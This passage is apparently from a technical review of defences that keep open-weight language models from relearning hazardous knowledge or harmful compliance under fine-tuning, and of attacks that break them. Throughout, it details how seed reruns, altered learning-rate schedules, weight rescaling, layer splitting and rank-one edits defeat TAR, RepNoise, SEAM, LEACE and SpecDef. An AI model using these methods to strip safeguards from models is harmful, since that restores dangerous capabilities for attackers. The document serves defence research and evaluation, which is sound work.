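| Computer security | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR appears far more resistant than RMU, but it lowers general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. An attacker can try many attacks and keep the best result, so resistance averaged over attacks overstates the protection. Tamirisa and colleagues report that LoRA attacks and attacks with unfamiliar learning rates worked better than the others. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, prompts designed to get harmful answers worked 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary model.

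### Running the same attack again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated three of the TAR paper's attacks on the biology model that TAR's inventors had published, using the inventors' own code. Each attack was run five times with different random seeds, which determine chance events in training such as the order of the examples. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. Those figures were within the range of the new runs, but the best run of every attack scored above 60%. An attacker could therefore break the defence by repeating the same attack a few times with different seeds.

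Switching to a widely used training program made the attacks more reliable. So did a small change to the learning rate schedule, in which Qi and colleagues raised the rate more gradually at the start and then lowered it over time. With that schedule, training on the retain data also restored much of the hazardous knowledge.

This seems to happen because TAR makes the first gradients extremely large. At the original settings, the first few updates moved the weights so far that the loss rose sharply, and the model often didn't recover. Starting with very small steps avoided most of this, and the loss then fell smoothly towards zero. TAR's resistance in these tests looks a lot like the early explosion that its inventors had seen with the older loss and tried to avoid.

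These results also affect how to interpret TAR's score of 0.36 in the tests by Che and colleagues, whose attacks lasted at most 50 updates, compared with 1,000 for Qi and colleagues. TAR probably slows an attacker down, and some attack settings still worked poorly against it, but it doesn't provide the protection claimed in the original paper, which was resistance to as many as 5,000 updates. A later version claims only "hundreds of steps", and its acknowledgements credit Qi and several of his colleagues with useful discussions.

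General ability also fell more than the original tests suggested. Qi and colleagues gave these percentage scores for the unedited model and the second version of the biology model.

| Test | Unedited model | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects, multiple choice | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics problems | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 20.4 | 4.2 |
| Varied reasoning problems | 56.1 | 24.9 |
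| Writing short programs | 54.7 | 21.1 |

The drop of about 11 points on academic subjects is similar to what Tamirisa and colleagues reported. The other tests require written answers, and the model often wrote nonsense. It did the same when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" The edit also weakened some of the model's existing safety training. On one set of harmful requests, the share the model answered rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

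The first version of the biology model had kept more hazardous knowledge than the standard test showed. It scored near chance on that test, which was based on the model's preferred answer letter. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and graded its written answers, it scored above 45%. TAR's developers had meanwhile found that biology text had got into their retain data. They fixed this in the second version, and changing the format no longer raised the score, but the model was much less fluent in ordinary biology than the first version.

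### Making harmful training damage the model

TAR's inventors wanted fine-tuning to achieve nothing. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, want it to ruin the model. Their method, SEAM, covers refusals of harmful requests and works on gradients. Let $g_a$ be the gradient on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones. The gradient account of why erased concepts return also works in reverse: if the product $g_a \cdot g_b$ is negative, each small update towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM encourages this by adding the cosine of the angle between the two gradients to its training loss:

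$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{refuse}} + \beta\,\frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, so an attacker needs more updates and does more damage along the way. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights. SEAM estimates these derivatives by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change.

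Before any attack, the SEAM edit only slightly reduced Llama 2 7B's general performance. The original model averaged 51.6% on four general tests, and the edited model averaged 50.8%. The edited model also learned harmless new tasks about as well as the original.

In one of the tougher tests, the harmful training examples came from categories left out of SEAM's training. At the lowest learning rate, a classifier-based harmfulness score was 27.1% for the ordinary model and 11.7% for SEAM. At ten times that rate, the scores were 77.5% and zero, but SEAM's average on the general tests had dropped to 26.6%. At the second-lowest rate, SEAM's harmfulness score was 1.5% and the model still worked fairly well, so SEAM's protection doesn't depend entirely on the model collapsing.

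Self-destruction is a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because the attacker still has the file they downloaded. If a training run ruins one copy, the attacker loses only that run and can start again with other settings.

They could also train on harmful and ordinary text together. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two gradients. Unless $c$ is exactly $-1$, a small enough step along

$$-\left(\frac{g_a}{\|g_a\|} + \frac{g_b}{\|g_b\|}\right)$$

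lowers both losses. For $c = -0.9$, it lowers the harmful loss about 22% as much as a step of the same length straight down the harmful gradient. The attack is slower but, at least at first, does no damage to ordinary ability. SEAM also sets the angle only at the released weights, and it may change as the attacker moves away from them.

In practice, SEAM did better than this argument might suggest. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% harmful examples and 80% ordinary data, the harmfulness score was 76.6% for the ordinary model and 9.5% for SEAM. They also report that SEAM held up when the attacker added a term to preserve ordinary ability, but they say future work should examine attacks that pursue one harmful task while preserving the model's abilities. These fine-tuning results come from SEAM's inventors, so they deserve the same caution as TAR's first results. *Open-Weight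 LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found that TAR and SEAM can also fail against attacks that need no training.

### Removing what the attacker could build on

Another approach is to remove more of the information an attacker could use. RMU scrambles activations at a single layer, whereas RepNoise pushes them towards random noise at every layer, so that no part of the network keeps usable information about the target. Its inventors reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

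Qi and colleagues found that this result also depended on chance. The original RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the most successful runs at two of the three main learning rates made the model almost as harmful as one without the defence. With more common training software, the defended model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. RepNoise's inventors had warned that high learning rates could break the defence, but it had held at these rates in their own tests.

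The method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is more selective about what it scrambles. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the few directions with the most variation, called the dominant components, account for most of the differences between one text and another. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary edits mainly change the activations along these dominant components, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. Retraining reverses much less of the change along the minor components, where the activations vary little.

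They explain this with a simplified model of training. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $c$ is now a positive constant, the share of the edit that retraining undoes after $T$ updates is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

If 10 updates of retraining undo 90% of the change in one direction, they undo only about 2.3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Reaching 90% there takes 1,000 updates. The derivation assumes that the weights move only a little and that the attacker's text varies in much the same directions as the forget data.

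Minor Component Unlearning, the resulting method, tries to put the edit where recovery is slow. Before it computes the unlearning loss, it removes the dominant directions $v_k$ from each activation $h$:

$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (h \cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

The first direction, $v_0$, points along the average activation, and $K$ is typically between 8 and 32. The RMU version then pushes $P(h)$, rather than $h$, towards the random target.

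Xiao and colleagues also added the technique to a stronger edit that combines MLP Breaking with CIR. MLP Breaking makes the outputs of certain layers unlike their original values, and CIR, an earlier technique, filters dominant directions out of the weight updates. The table gives accuracy before and after an attack that trains the model on four-fifths of the forgotten facts and tests it on the rest.

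| Method | Computer security | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR, minor components | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The last row is impressive, especially as general knowledge fell by at most 1.3 points from 65.1%, but the row above already shows most of the improvement over RMU. Adding minor components to plain RMU barely helped on the two hazardous subjects, and that version lost 13 to 19 points of general knowledge.

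The extra benefit seems to come from avoiding the dominant directions. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead, the computer security scores after the attack were 36.9% and 37.6%, compared with 31.6% when they removed the dominant ones. Among models with similar scores before the attack, using minor components lowered the score after the attack from 38.9% to 32.6% on computer security and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology.

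However, only about 41 computer-security questions and 29 biology questions were left for measuring recovery, so the difference on biology amounts to little more than one question. The inventors also ran all the attacks themselves. Given what happened to TAR and RepNoise, outsiders should try other seeds, training programs and learning rates before anyone relies on these results.

### Several hundred updates

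In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues estimate that the most tamper-resistant defences to survive outside testing last for several hundred updates. Ordinary safety training and unlearning usually fail within dozens. The estimate covers defences that developers apply through training algorithms, including those designed specifically to resist tampering. They add that methods that resist tampering for longer tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did.

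Developers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, which makes the defences look stronger than they are. Each update usually averages over a batch of examples. At 32 examples per update, a defence that survives 10,000 examples may have withstood only 313 updates.

Several hundred updates are a small obstacle for someone who has the data and a suitable computer. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They suggest that developers could improve the defence by training against a wider variety of attacks, running it for much longer, or applying it during the original training. They also say that edits to a finished model may have fundamental limits.

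### Training a new model on the edited model's outputs

If the problem is what an edit leaves behind in the weights, a developer could discard those weights and keep only the model's behaviour. Distillation does this by training a second model, the student, to copy the first one's outputs. For a given text $x$, let $p_E(w \mid x)$ be the edited model's probability that the next word is $w$, and $p_\theta(w \mid x)$ the student's. The student can learn by minimising

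$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_w p_E(w \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_E(w \mid x)}{p_\theta(w \mid x)}\right]$$

which is zero when the two models agree completely. The student never sees the edited model's weights or activations. Knowledge that the edit suppressed without removing can therefore reach the student only if it affects the outputs.

The student can start from random weights, which makes this almost as much work as training a new model. It can also start from the edited weights with random noise added. That should take less computing power, but the old knowledge may remain if too little noise is added.

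Distillation can still pass on traces of the target. If the edited model has learned never to output "1948" in answers about the World Health Organization, a student that copies it closely won't output that year either.

The evidence so far is small-scale. O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 proof of concept by Lee and colleagues, who combined distillation with filtered data and found that this robustly suppressed capabilities. The student models had at most 500 million parameters, and the longest attacks were 500 updates. That would be a good result by the standards of outside testing, but it may not carry over to a model a hundred times the size.

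### Keeping the target out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues avoided having to remove hazardous biology from a trained model by filtering it out of the text before training. Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document for words from a list that a language model compiled, and clears documents with too few matches, which make up about 92% of the main training text. In the second, a small classifier identifies which of the remaining documents are actually about hazardous biology.

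They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered text. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list had flagged, 8.42% of the main training text. A looser filter used the classifier in the last phase of training, where it cut the share of discarded documents from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtered models were trained on some documents more than once to replace the discarded text.

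Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On the standard hazardous-biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could get right from the answer options alone. They also ran a test in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models scored at chance. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions, as intended, but circuit breaking lowered them further.

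The advantage of filtering appeared under fine-tuning, where the filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 updates on 305 million tokens of text about the target. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of earlier defences applied after training. Unlike circuit breaking, filtering also survived further training on encyclopaedia text.

This is the strongest tamper resistance reported for a language model of this size, with no measurable loss of ability outside biology. However, the inventors ran these attacks too, and Casper and O'Brien led both this study and the 2026 review that praises it. Rosati and colleagues base their doubts about the role of filtering on a later rescaling test.

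The models were fairly weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on the hazardous-biology benchmark, and none of the models had the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Filtering may work differently in a larger model that learns more from each document.

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues cite one study that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and another that found it gave no lasting protection for narrower scientific topics. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers rarely publish how much text they removed. It is also unclear what a filter should remove on computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

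O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by teaching the model false biology. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous texts to include errors, then added the rewritten texts to the last phase of training. This seemed to slow the attacks slightly but gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Training on the false texts often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because even wrong biology helped them guess what a right answer looks like.

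A more basic weakness of filtering is that users can supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An attacker could supply such passages automatically by connecting the model to a search engine.

How much this helps the attacker is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own subject better than novices do, and that a model that knows nothing about the subject may likewise be worse at finding and using the right sources. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

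Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail these questions even when the answer was in the prompt. It also improved resistance to several other attacks, so the two defences complement each other. No model in the study withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

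## What can be proved about resistance to retraining

Testing can show only that a defence survived the attacks someone tried, and TAR and RepNoise both did worse when other people ran the attacks. A proof could cover every attack of a given kind. It would derive a minimum recovery time from something a developer can measure before release, such as how much information about the target remains in the weights.

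Two papers from late 2026 show that two natural candidates don't give such a minimum. Rosati and colleagues, in their paper on information content, prove that a model can hold no information about the target and still learn it in one update. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (Sharma and Khattar, 2026) proves that an attacker can change earlier layers to get around a layer that hides a concept from simple classifiers. Other theorems connect recovery time to the shape of the loss, but they assume the attacker trains in a particular way.

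### Information and speed

Mutual information measures how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is what remains for someone who has seen $Z$. If $Y$ is the result of a fair coin toss, $H(Y)$ is one bit. A photograph of the coin after it lands removes all the uncertainty, so it carries one bit of information about the toss, while a photograph of a different coin carries none. Requiring $Z$ to carry zero information about $Y$ is strict, because seeing $Z$ then can't help anyone guess $Y$, however much computing power they have.

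Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of the mutual information between the model and the target. A model with zero mutual information may still learn the target quickly, because recovery time depends on how training changes the model, and mutual information describes only the model at release.

A model with two weights shows the difference. Let its output for an input $x$ be $abx$. Multiplying $a$ by 4 and dividing $b$ by 4 changes no output, so $(a,b) = (0.5,\,0.5)$ and $(2,\,0.125)$ behave identically. Suppose we fine-tune both versions to output 1 when $x = 1$, with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$ and a step size of 0.1. Both start with an output of 0.25, but after one update the first outputs 0.289 and the second 0.553. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the large $a$ in the second version makes $b$ change quickly.

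More generally, suppose someone multiplies one group of weights by $\alpha$ and divides another by $\alpha$ without changing the outputs. In terms of the original weights, gradient descent on the rescaled model follows

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda\,P_\alpha \nabla L(\theta), \qquad P_\alpha = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha^{-2} & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha^{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker takes steps $\alpha^2$ times smaller in the first group and $\alpha^2$ times larger in the second. This holds for plain gradient descent, but other optimisers need separate analysis.

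It follows that a guarantee based on information can be no better than the recovery time of the fastest rescaled version. If $B(I)$ is the guaranteed minimum number of updates for a model with information $I$, then

$$B(I) \le \inf_g \, \tau(T_g(\theta))$$

where $T_g(\theta)$ runs over the rescaled versions of the weights and $\tau$ is the recovery time under a fixed attack. The guarantee has to hold for all these versions because they all have the same $I$. This alone doesn't make the guarantee useless, since even the fastest version might be slow.

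Rosati and colleagues give an example in which recovery takes one update. Let the input $X$ be $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, let the correct answer be $Y = X$, and let the model output $aX$. At $a = 0$ the output is always zero, so it carries no information about $Y$. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$ and its gradient at zero is $-1$, so one update with a step size of 1 gives $a = 1$, and the output is then always correct. Removing all information about $Y$ from a model's output therefore does not guarantee that recovery will take more than one update.

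The same example applies to filtered training data. Training on harmless data can store a useful skill in a second weight while $a$ stays at zero, so the weights contain no information about the excluded data. The attacker then changes only $a$ and leaves the useful skill intact.

The construction strongly favours the attacker, because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to pass it on. It disproves a universal guarantee but doesn't predict how fast a real filtered model will learn. Recovery also depends on which blank model the attacker starts from. With output $abX$, recovery takes one update from $(a,b) = (0,1)$, but at $(0,0)$ both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

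Rosati and colleagues also tried this on a small language model, Pythia-160M. They froze its main network and added final layers that ignored the input, so the model had no information about the news topics it was supposed to recognise. They then shrank one frozen matrix by different amounts, which did not change the outputs. With the matrix at full size, the model typically reached 70% accuracy after one update. At a fiftieth of that size it took about 306 updates, and at slightly smaller sizes it did not reach 70% within 500. An attacker could cancel the whole slowdown by choosing a larger step size.

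### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

Large language models can be rescaled in much the same way. In an attention layer, each head multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys to determine how much one word should draw on another. Multiplying all the queries by some number and dividing all the keys by the same number leaves every product unchanged. This rescaling takes one pass over the weights and needs no training or data.

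The edited BERT-Tiny model had relearned its target more slowly than a model that never knew it. It needed 280 updates to relearn the target, but only 25 after Rosati and colleagues rescaled its queries and keys. Part of the slowness may therefore have come from how the edit left the weights scaled, though this was a single run and nobody rescaled the model that had never learned the target.

They then tested the models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained with and without hazardous biology in the data. They fine-tuned every weight for 293 updates on multiple-choice questions and held out 100 others for testing. Each row of the table gives averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

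| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to slow it down | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to speed it up | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

On the training questions, rescaling the weights removed the filtered model's apparent resistance. It also made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model still contained the biology knowledge. An evaluator who compares recovery times without trying rescaling may be measuring how the weights happen to be scaled.

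The paper's introduction goes further and calls the original resistance results "simply artifacts of the parameterization". These runs don't support that. Accuracy on the training questions can rise through memorisation, and on the held-out questions the rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower than the unfiltered one. With 100 questions, that is a difference of six answers, too few to show whether a gap remains.

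Rosati and colleagues sped up only the filtered model, so the most useful comparison is also missing. An attacker who can rescale a filtered model can rescale an unfiltered one too, and by the paper's own argument, the comparison should be between the fastest version of each.

The three runs used the same held-out questions and differed only in the order of the training examples, so they don't measure how much the result depends on the choice of questions. They also cover only one kind of attack, 293 updates of plain gradient descent on quiz questions, while the attacks by O'Brien and colleagues used text about the subject and ran for much longer. Before rescaling, the filtered model did only about as well on the held-out questions as always choosing the longest answer does on the standard quiz, so some of what it learned may have been how to take the test.

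An earlier result suggests filtering did slow the attacker somewhat. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues used a different optimiser and needed about 126 updates to bring the filtered model above 60% at the highest learning rate they tried. A model edited with TAR took about 66, although it came from a different base model. The information paper later restricts its conclusion to these runs and this attack budget, which is a fairer summary than its introduction.

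### What a linear eraser guarantees

Some methods have proven guarantees, but these concern what a classifier can detect in the model's activations, not whether the edit survives retraining. The best known is LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which provably stops every linear classifier from detecting a chosen concept and changes the activations as little as possible. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results.

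Let $x$ be the list of activations for one input. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes LEACE, in slightly different notation, as

$$E(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average list of activations and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. The factor $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. For a yes-or-no concept, $P$ then picks out the single direction in which the average with the concept differs from the average without it, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result makes the two averages equal.

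A concept can still be recoverable when the averages are equal. Suppose examples with the concept have activations $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and examples without it have $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both averages are $(0,0)$, so under the usual training losses no linear classifier can get a lower loss than a constant guess. But the product of the two numbers is $1$ whenever the concept is present and $-1$ whenever it is absent. A straight line can also put three of the four points on the correct side, because the guarantee applies to the loss and not to accuracy.

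*Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that, for this reason, nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) found that the concept can leak even without a nonlinear classifier. Under certain assumptions, the predictions of a yes-or-no classifier trained on the erased activations can't reveal the concept, but the predictions of a classifier with several categories can reveal it, sometimes completely.

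Numerical precision also affects how well erasure works. Sharma and Khattar applied LEACE to the features of an image classifier, then tried to predict the erased class with a linear method. With all calculations in single precision, rounding left a faint trace of the class that the method could amplify, and its accuracy was 83% to 96%. In double precision, its accuracy fell to about 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on new images was still 58.5% to 59.8%, because LEACE's guarantee applies only to the data used to fit it.

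### Going around the eraser

All of this assumes that the activations reaching the eraser don't change. Sharma and Khattar let the attacker change the earlier layers and then choose a new linear classifier, but not alter the eraser. A real attacker could delete the eraser, so this restriction makes the attack harder than it would be in practice.

The attacker works out whether the concept is present before the eraser sees the activations, then writes the answer into a direction that the eraser lets through. Write the eraser as $E(z) = Az + c$, where $A$ is a matrix and $c$ a fixed offset. Let $g(x)$ be a score that is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. The attacker changes the activations to

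$$x + s\,g(x)\,u$$

where $u$ is the chosen direction and $s$ sets the strength. A linear classifier $h$ after the eraser, with its own offset chosen to cancel $c$, then outputs

$$h^\top A x + s\,(h^\top A u)\,g(x)$$

The first term is what the classifier would have computed anyway, and the second is the attacker's score. As long as $h^\top A u$ is positive, the attacker's score determines the answer when $s$ is large enough.

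By the theorem, this is possible exactly when some allowed classifier can detect at least one direction that the eraser passes on. If the attacker may use any linear classifier, the eraser can prevent this only by giving the same output for every input, which would make the model useless. When $g$ is linear, the change to the earlier layers has rank one, about the smallest change that LoRA can express.

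As Sharma and Khattar say, the condition is elementary, since an eraser that removes one direction out of 512 leaves the other 511 available for retraining. The experiments are more informative because they measure how much data the attacker needs and how far the activations have to move. They used six pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, such as cats and dogs, with five runs for each pair.

With eight labelled images, 2,000 unlabelled ones and an average change of 10% in the activations, the attack reached 79.8% accuracy. The attacker's own score, fitted to the eight labelled images, was right about 83% of the time when read directly, before the eraser. The attack recovered 91.2% of that score's gain over guessing, which doesn't mean it restored 91.2% of what the original model could do. A 2.5% change recovered only 52% of the gain, and a 1% change recovered 25%.

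The 10% result is also an average, and only 20 of the 30 runs recovered at least 90% of the gain. All 30 reached that level only when the activations changed by 50%. The count of eight labels excludes the 10,720 labels that the researchers used while designing the attack on two other pairings of classes.

The attack can also be hard to notice. The researchers gave the model a second classifier for the eight other classes and chose $u$ so that this classifier's scores, and therefore its predictions, didn't change. Two independent tests of the activations did lose 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points at the 10% setting. An evaluator could set a limit on how much the activations may change, but nobody can enforce that limit on a downloaded model.

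Ordinary fine-tuning got past the eraser just as easily. The researchers kept the eraser in place, fine-tuned the last block of the network on 4,000 labelled images, and compared the result with three controls.

| Model | After 10 updates | After 50 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE in place | 91.7 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| No eraser | 91.5 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Random edit in place of LEACE | 91.6 | 95.7 | 96.5 |
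| No eraser, last block reset to random weights | 79.4 | 93.0 | 95.7 |

LEACE caused no measurable delay, but the first test came after ten updates, so it could have missed a shorter delay. A model with no eraser learned the task just as fast, so the quick rise to 91.7% isn't evidence that the eraser had hidden something. The head start came from the pretrained network. The experiment can't show how much of it was specific to these classes, because there was no network pretrained without them for comparison.

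These tests use image classifiers with a fixed linear layer. Most safety edits to image generators and language models change weights throughout the network, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Guarantees from curvature

Recovery time depends on how the loss changes as the weights move, so a useful guarantee probably has to involve the loss. Curvature is the obvious property to start with. If the loss forms a valley with steep sides and an almost flat floor, an attacker must take small steps to avoid bouncing between the sides, which makes progress along the floor slow. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$.

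Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, train a model so that $\kappa$ is large for a harmful task and small for its ordinary one. They rely on a standard result for gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size:

$$\|w_t - w_*\|^2 \le \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|w_0 - w_*\|^2$$

Here $w_t$ are the attacker's weights after $t$ updates and $w_*$ are the best possible weights. The theory covers linear models and an attacker who freezes the released features and trains only a linear layer on top. Even in this setting, the defence is impossible if the harmful data and the ordinary data vary most and least in the same directions, because no choice of features can then make training slow on one task while keeping it fast on the other.

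The inequality also points the wrong way for a defender. It limits how far the attacker can still be from the goal, so a large $\kappa$ allows a slow attack without forcing one. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, raise this objection. For example, take the loss

$$L(w_1,w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w_1^2 + 0.0001\,w_2^2\right)$$

which has $\kappa = 10{,}000$. An attacker who starts at $(0, 100)$ with a step size of 1 needs about 23,000 updates to reduce the loss from 0.5 to 0.005. An attacker who starts at $(1, 0)$ also has a loss of 0.5, but reaches zero in one update. The gradient is 100 times larger at the second starting point.

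Nguyen and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound that includes the gradients. Let $G_t$ be the gap between the loss after $t$ updates and the lowest possible loss. If $\kappa > 2$ and the step size $\lambda$ is between $1/(\kappa\sigma_{\max})$ and $2/\sigma_{\max}$, then

$$G_t \ge \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3t} G_0 \;-\; C\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3(t-1-i)} \|\nabla L(\theta_i)\|^2$$

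where $C = \left(\lambda - \frac{1}{\kappa\sigma_{\max}}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$. The paper prints the sum starting from $i=1$, which can't be right: for the attacker who finished in one update, the bound would then leave almost all of the loss in place. Including the first gradient fixes this.

This limits the attacker's progress, but only under strong assumptions. The loss must curve upwards in every direction, which the loss of a large network generally doesn't. The attacker must use plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at every update, with a fixed step size. The sum also includes gradients from later in the attacker's training, and flattening the loss around the released weights gives the developer little control over those.

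BECON, the defence built on this theory, did well against short attacks. After five passes through harmful training data, 1.0% of its answers to malicious prompts were harmful, compared with 42.6% for TAR. BECON's rate rose to 27.5% after 20 passes and 52.5% after 100, close to TAR's 54.9%. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues use rescaling as a defence. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the strongest directions of a few weight matrices by a large factor and adds layers that cancel the effect on the outputs. The rescaling raises the curvature of the loss so much that fine-tuning with ordinary step sizes ruins the model. When they used a factor of 10,000 on a model edited with ELM, every fine-tuning attack in their main test ruined the model within about 13 updates on average.

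The same paper proves that an attacker can undo this by adding layers. If the largest factor in any of $n$ layers is $M$, the attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by splitting each layer into $k$ layers and spreading the factor between them, which adds at most $(k-1)n$ layers. With $k = 3$, a factor of a million becomes 100. When the researchers altered only one layer by a factor of a million, adding two layers let the attack succeed in 100 updates, compared with 80 for the unaltered model. When they altered every layer of a small model, the attacker needed about six times as many parameters. Rosati and colleagues prove that the same approach works against a broad class of defences that rely on slowing the attacker's progress.

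An attacker can get around SpecDef even more easily by multiplying the added layers back into their neighbours, which, as the paper acknowledges, restores ordinary weights without any training. The paper suggests that such methods could be useful where nobody is trying to defeat them, for instance to stop a company from accidentally removing a model's safeguards. At present, though, SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, including any the company intended.

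## Stating the attacker's budget in an evaluation

No theorem yet covers a realistic attacker, so claims of tamper resistance have to rest on tests, and the result of a test means little without the budget behind it. Proud and Fram put the requirements into one criterion. In slightly different notation, an edit that turns the original weights $\theta_0$ into $\theta$ passes if

$$\Delta U(\theta;\theta_0) \le \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{a \in A(B),\; f \in F} M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le m$$

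The first condition limits $\Delta U$, the drop in the abilities the developer wants to keep, to $\delta$, the largest drop the developer will accept. The second requires the score on the target to be at most $m$ for every attack and question format. $A(B)$ is the set of all attacks within budget $B$, $a(\theta)$ is the model after attack $a$, and "cast" rounds the weights to the precision in which people run the model. $M_f$ is the score on the target when the evaluator uses question format $f$, and $F$ is the set of formats.

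### What goes wrong when a part is missing

If the evaluator tries too few kinds of attack, the maximum comes out too low. Proud and Fram trained six models to refuse questions about film directors, and gave three of them extra training against abliteration, an attack that removes from the weights the direction associated with refusal. Under abliteration, those three still refused 88.8% to 99.9% of the questions, while the other three refused none. But eight updates of fine-tuning were enough to break all six, so an evaluator who tried only abliteration would have wrongly reported a very strong defence.

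The question format matters after an attack as well as before it. In a related experiment, Proud and Fram used abliteration to remove the refusals from five defended models. The attacked models named the right director at most 46.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% to 61.1% for models without the defence. Given four names to choose from, they ranked the right one first 94% to 99% of the time. These high figures partly reflect selection, because Proud and Fram kept only attacks that left this ranking score above 90%, but the models clearly retained the facts.

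A skill should be scored by having the model do the task. Proud and Fram tracked Perl edits by the drop in the likelihood the model assigned to correct programs, which is much faster to measure than running the programs it writes. At the same drop in likelihood, models edited with RepNoise had lost 76% to 93% of their original success rate, while models edited with NPO had lost only 8% to 15%. The scoring arithmetic differed somewhat between the two groups, but the gap is wide enough to make likelihood a poor substitute for testing whether the code works.

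The limit on damage stops a ruined model from passing. The criterion applies this limit before the attack, which is enough when $M$ measures knowledge or skill, because an attack that wrecks the model will also score badly on the target. It isn't enough when $M$ measures compliance with harmful requests, because a wrecked model may comply with every request but give useless answers. In that case, the evaluator also has to check what the model can do after the attack.

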